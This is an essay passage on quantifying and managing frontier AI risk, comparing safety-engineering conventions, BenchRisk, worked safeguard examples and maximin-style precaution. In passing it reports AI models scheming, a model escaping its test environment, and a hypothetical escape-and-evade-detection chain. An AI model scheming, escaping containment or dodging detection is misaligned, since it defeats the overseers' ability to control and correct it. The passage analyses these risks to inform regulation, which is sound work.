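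This problem is worse when the possible harm is extinction. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity appears to be infinite. Multiplying infinity by 1 in 100 or by 1 in a billion gives the same result, so no safeguard could reduce the calculated risk. They mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used a training method to reduce scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. An assessor who treated the severity as infinite would calculate the same risk before and after that improvement.

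Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a principle in British safety regulation, eases the problem. Under ALARP, whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But this also requires some idea of how large the benefit is. If the severity of a catastrophe is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the developer can never stop reducing the risk. ALARP therefore works only if the assessor gives the catastrophe a finite severity or judges safety measures another way, such as by whether other careful developers use them.

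Even with finite values, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf doubts that assessors can do this for each harm, because AI models fail in new and unpredictable ways. Khlaaf and Myers West add in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that no legislature or other public body has agreed on a limit, so AI companies choose their own. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose each person to a yearly risk of death no higher than about 1 in 10,000, similar to the risks of everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate risks and leave others to decide whether to accept them.

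Starr's limit would be a poor one for frontier AI. Each person's risk would be at the limit if human extinction had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, or if unrelated accidents killed 800,000 people a year worldwide, but humanity would survive the accidents. Safety engineers therefore distinguish individual risk from societal risk, which is the probability of a single event with many deaths. A limit for frontier AI would have to cover societal risk.

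The case for severity ranking is stronger if the ranking only determines how much evidence a developer needs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes this principle from aviation but not aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, because AI has no comparable failure data and its failure modes are not well defined. Navaie accepts that no finite set of tests can cover the unlimited inputs of a general-purpose model. Clinical trials cannot cover every kind of patient either, yet they make claims about drugs much easier to check. The checks Navaie wants include independent verification, which was missing from all ten alignment papers in a small pilot study.

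The American military standard also separates systems within the top grade by how much control the software has. A model that ran a power station with nobody able to intervene would have a criticality index of 1, while one that only gave the operators optional advice would have an index of 3. This distinction makes sense when the danger comes from the model's own actions. It does not work for misuse, because the standard treats a person who can ignore the software's advice as a form of protection, whereas in misuse the danger comes from the person being advised, such as someone planning an attack.

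### Safeguards outside the model

Few of an AI developer's defences are as independent as a hardware limiter, which caps the flow from a pump whatever the software does. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the model itself, so it would not count as an external safeguard under the logic of IEC 62304. A separate filter is outside the model, but it is often another language model with similar training, and a disguised request may get past both. Human checkers have an advantage because, as Lohn points out, the diversity of human operators gives some protection against a whole fleet failing in the same way, which thousands of copies of one AI model cannot provide.

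Unlike a pump, an AI model could also search for a way around its safeguards. OpenAI's models found a way out of their test environment, so a containment failure rate measured with weaker models could be far too low for stronger ones. The pump calculation multiplies the software's failure probability by the limiter's because one failure does not cause the other, but a capable model could cause both.

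Some safeguards do remain independent of the AI model. A company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers whichever model they have used, and an electricity company can keep manual controls that no hacker can reach. The best argument for assuming that a model's own safeguards fail is that it would give developers and governments a reason to build protections like these, just as the rule for medical software rewards manufacturers for adding hardware limiters.

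Rigour levels are harder to transfer to frontier AI. A higher safety class requires more careful design and checking because the design of ordinary software determines what it does. Khlaaf argues that the design of an AI model determines how it learns but not what it learns. When Khlaaf wrote in 2023, methods such as formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, had no developed equivalent for these models.

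Feakins and colleagues also expect formal methods to struggle, but they think AI developers could adopt many of the other software conventions. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it did not crash in tests. AI developers could similarly keep dangerous material out of the training data, record every known hazard in a log and continue monitoring after release. They compare the AI companies' safety levels to the safety integrity levels used in industry and would like standards bodies to define the AI levels. Both kinds of level have the same weakness, since nobody has shown how much the work required at a higher level reduces the failure rate.

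### Harm without a failure

Assuming that software fails is pessimistic only if failure is the main route to harm. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates the expected loss from a failure by multiplying the probability of the failure, the probability that it leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. This calculation leaves out harm from misuse and from behaviour the developer intended. If a model correctly explains how to manage a company's network to someone who plans to attack it, nothing has failed, so setting the failure probability to one does not account for any resulting harm.

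Assessors also have to agree on which harms to list. Feakins and colleagues give the example of goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal that does not match what they want. The resulting model could flatter its users or cause a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues ask whether goal misspecification becomes a hazardous event only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide.

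Even a complete list does not give the total risk, because the entries can overlap or share causes, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. The 24 risks in the Delphi study have the same problem.

### Starting at one and lowering the number

The probability-one convention can serve as a starting point, with the probability lowered later. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, use it this way in BenchRisk, a tool that rates AI benchmarks by how well they avoid misleading the people who rely on them. They found 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone. Each starts with a likelihood of 1.0, which is reduced if the benchmark's creators have adopted some of 196 countermeasures.

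One problem is that developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, which makes it easier to tune a model to the test. BenchRisk starts with a likelihood of 1.0 and gives this problem a severity of 0.8, so the initial risk is their product, 0.8. If the benchmark's creators restrict access, the likelihood falls by 70% to 0.3, and the risk falls to 0.24. The effects of further countermeasures multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter.

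This is a better model for frontier AI than a permanent assumption of failure, because missing safeguards still count against a system but improvements earn credit. A regulator would need to be stricter about that credit than BenchRisk is. The size of each reduction, such as the 70%, is an expert's judgement. Multiplying the reductions assumes that the countermeasures work independently, the same assumption that Knight and Leveson had to reject for separately written programs. BenchRisk also plans to accept, without evidence, benchmark creators' statements about what they have done. The scoring is partly subjective too. Five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 countermeasures.

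BenchRisk measures how reliable tests are, not the risk of a catastrophe, but its results are relevant to the problem of undefined use. Sixteen of the 26 benchmarks had no countermeasure against defining a task too broadly for the benchmark to cover reasonably well.

### One release decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 groups a year try to black out a region by hacking its electricity company, and a developer is deciding whether to release a model that could help them. The attacks succeed 2% of the time if the model's safeguard holds and 5% of the time if it fails. The safeguard either holds against every group or fails against every group, which could happen if someone posted a way around it online.

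If the developer assumes that the safeguard fails, it expects 20 × 0.05 = 1.0 blackouts a year, compared with 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 if the safeguard holds. The assumption therefore overstates the expected number of blackouts by a factor of at most 2.5, however reliable the safeguard is. That error is small compared with the disagreements among experts on AI risk. The convention works well here because only one probability is missing and the safeguard's failure makes a limited difference.

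Setting unknown probabilities to one works very badly when several are missing. Suppose a catastrophe would require a model to attempt an escape, get past its containment and then avoid detection, and each step has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 in 1,000. Setting all three probabilities to one overstates the risk by a factor of 1,000, and a developer that treated catastrophe as certain could not release the model.

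Even in the blackout example, the factor of 2.5 applies only to the total risk. Suppose attackers would also succeed 2% of the time without the model. Releasing it then adds 0.6 blackouts a year if the safeguard fails and none if it holds. With a 1% chance of failure, the release adds 0.006 a year on average, so assuming failure overstates the added risk by a factor of 100. The convention is therefore much less useful to a regulator who limits the risk each model adds than to one who limits the total.

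Suppose the developer can choose between two safeguards. Safeguard A has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and safeguard B has a 50% chance.

Ranking by severity alone gives the model the same highest severity grade with either safeguard, because a blackout can kill people in hospitals and homes.

Worst-case analysis gives 1.0 blackouts a year with either safeguard, because it assumes the safeguard has failed. The analysis is useful because it prompts the developer to look for a backup. If the electricity company's manual controls would stop nine in ten of the attacks that otherwise succeed, the figure falls to 0.1, a bigger improvement than either safeguard could offer. But the analysis gives the developer no reason to pay more for safeguard A.

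With elicited values, the developer asks experts how likely each safeguard is to fail. If they answer 0.01 for safeguard A and 0.5 for safeguard B, the expected number of blackouts is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.406 with A and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 with B. If a blackout costs $1 billion, A is worth about $294 million a year more than B. The estimates can be useful even if the experts disagree widely. If one expert gave A a 1% chance of failing and another gave it 50%, the expected number of blackouts with A would be 0.55 using a simple average and 0.45 using the geometric mean of the odds, both below the 0.7 for B.

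A quantitative model can also include connections between the factors. Suppose news of a failed safeguard attracts another 20 groups. A failure then leads to 40 × 0.05 = 2.0 blackouts a year. The expected number is 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.416 with safeguard A and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.2 with safeguard B.

| Method | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-only ranking | Top grade | Top grade |
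| Worst-case analysis, no backup | 1.0 blackouts a year | 1.0 blackouts a year |
| Elicited values | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Quantitative model with extra attackers | 0.42 | 1.2 |

The model's figure for safeguard B is higher than the supposed worst case. The worst-case analysis combined a pessimistic assumption about the safeguard with a fixed number of attackers. A developer that relies on such an analysis needs to check which other numbers might change if the safeguard failed.

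The two failure probabilities also need very different amounts of evidence. A safeguard with a 50% chance of failing each year would survive five years only about 3% of the time, so five years without a failure would be enough to reject that figure with 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, supporting a 1% annual chance of failure from the service record alone would take about 300 years without a failure. The case for safeguard A therefore has to rely on tests and expert judgement.

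A cautious developer could follow BenchRisk's example by setting the failure probability at one and lowering it as evidence arrives. After five years without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the yearly probability would be about 45%, which gives at most 0.67 blackouts a year if the number of attackers stays at 20. But AI models and the methods for attacking them change in much less than five years.

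### When planning for the worst is rational

Assuming the worst is a small-scale version of the maximin rule, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule reasonable only in special circumstances. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, summarises them as follows:

- nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
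- the person choosing cares little about gaining more than the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have outcomes that this person could hardly accept.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. He imagines a choice between one option where you either receive $100 or are shot, and another where you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50.

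Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic. According to the philosopher Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this condition. It brings some probability back into the decision because, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged it very unlikely.

Adding a dose limiter to an infusion pump fits Gardiner's conditions well. Nobody knows how often the software will fail, an overdose can kill, and the limiter costs little compared with a patient's life. Some precautions for frontier AI fit too, such as disconnecting a computer from the internet before testing a model's hacking skills. Halting all frontier training fits much less well, because people might care a great deal about what they would lose. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

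Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, starting with the weakest. One is that the rule is trivial, because everyone would pay $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe, and the rule doesn't cover expensive precautions, since it applies only when people care little about what they give up. Another is that the rule requires infinite risk aversion, so someone following it would reject a 99.9999% chance of great wealth because of a 0.0001% chance of something terrible. Sunstein replies that the probabilities in this example are known, whereas the rule is for cases in which they are unknown.

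Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that there are cases where probabilities cannot be assigned, arguing that people's choices always imply probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers, which does not show that they know the odds. He finds the objection that complete ignorance is rare the strongest. Regulators can often say at least that a probability is between 1% and 5%.

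A range can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the developer in the blackout example knows only that safeguard A's failure probability is below 0.1 and safeguard B's is above 0.3. With 20 attackers, choosing A over B prevents at least 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 blackouts a year, worth $120 million. If A's extra cost is less than that, the developer should buy A, wherever the true values lie within those ranges. Sunstein calls this breakeven analysis. It is a better guide than maximin whenever even the least favourable values give a clear answer.

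Following maximin can also use up the money needed for other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities, along with lesser disasters that may have a 90% chance of happening. If it spends whatever is necessary to eliminate the first catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the disasters it could have predicted. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein had called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, with exceptions. One is an outcome so bad that preventing it is worth the cost even after the harm is multiplied by a very low probability. This exception is the most relevant to AI, but applying it requires a rough probability.

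The reason for being pessimistic also matters. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means assuming the worst because the probabilities are unclear, from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. Suppose new evidence shows that a safeguard has exactly a 1% chance of failing. A regulator who had assumed failure only because the probability was unclear should now use the 1%, while one who gives extra weight to catastrophes could accept the same number and still refuse the release.

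### When every option could end in catastrophe

Maximin can't rank options whose worst outcomes are equally bad. Training a more capable model might lead to human extinction, but so might refraining, if a less careful developer took the lead or a pandemic struck that the model would have helped to stop. Maximin treats the two options as equal even if extinction is a thousand times more likely with one of them. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues more generally that every option carries risks, so a government that tried to guard against all of them would forbid every step, "including no step at all".

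Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic can exclude some of these scenarios. Someone who opposes a pause because it might cause a catastrophe should have to explain how, and so should someone who proposes a pause because continued training might cause one. But if both explanations are credible, the regulator has to judge which catastrophe is more likely, and maximin is meant for cases in which nobody can make that judgement.

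The options are also harder to define than in Rawls's argument. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) points out that in Rawls's thought experiment, one decision-maker chooses between two clear alternatives. Climate policy has many decision-makers, and their measures can backfire. Strict emissions limits in one country may only drive polluting industries abroad, or may lead voters to elect a government that abandons climate policy. Similarly, an AI developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A pause agreed among all the leading developers would have a different worst case, so "pausing" covers several options.

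*There is no core to precaution*, a direct reply to Gardiner, goes further and argues that no single rule can capture what precaution means. It looks instead to the varied precautions people take in navigation. For AI, such practices might include releasing a model to a few users first, keeping the ability to withdraw it, and stopping when a test gives a surprising result.

These measures can improve the worst case without a better estimate of its probability. Suppose the developer in the blackout example first releases its model only to vetted companies, and 2 of the 20 groups still get access. If the safeguard fails, the expected number of blackouts is 18 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.46 a year, compared with 1.0 after a general release. The developer loses some sales and legitimate users wait longer, but it can widen access later if the safeguard holds.
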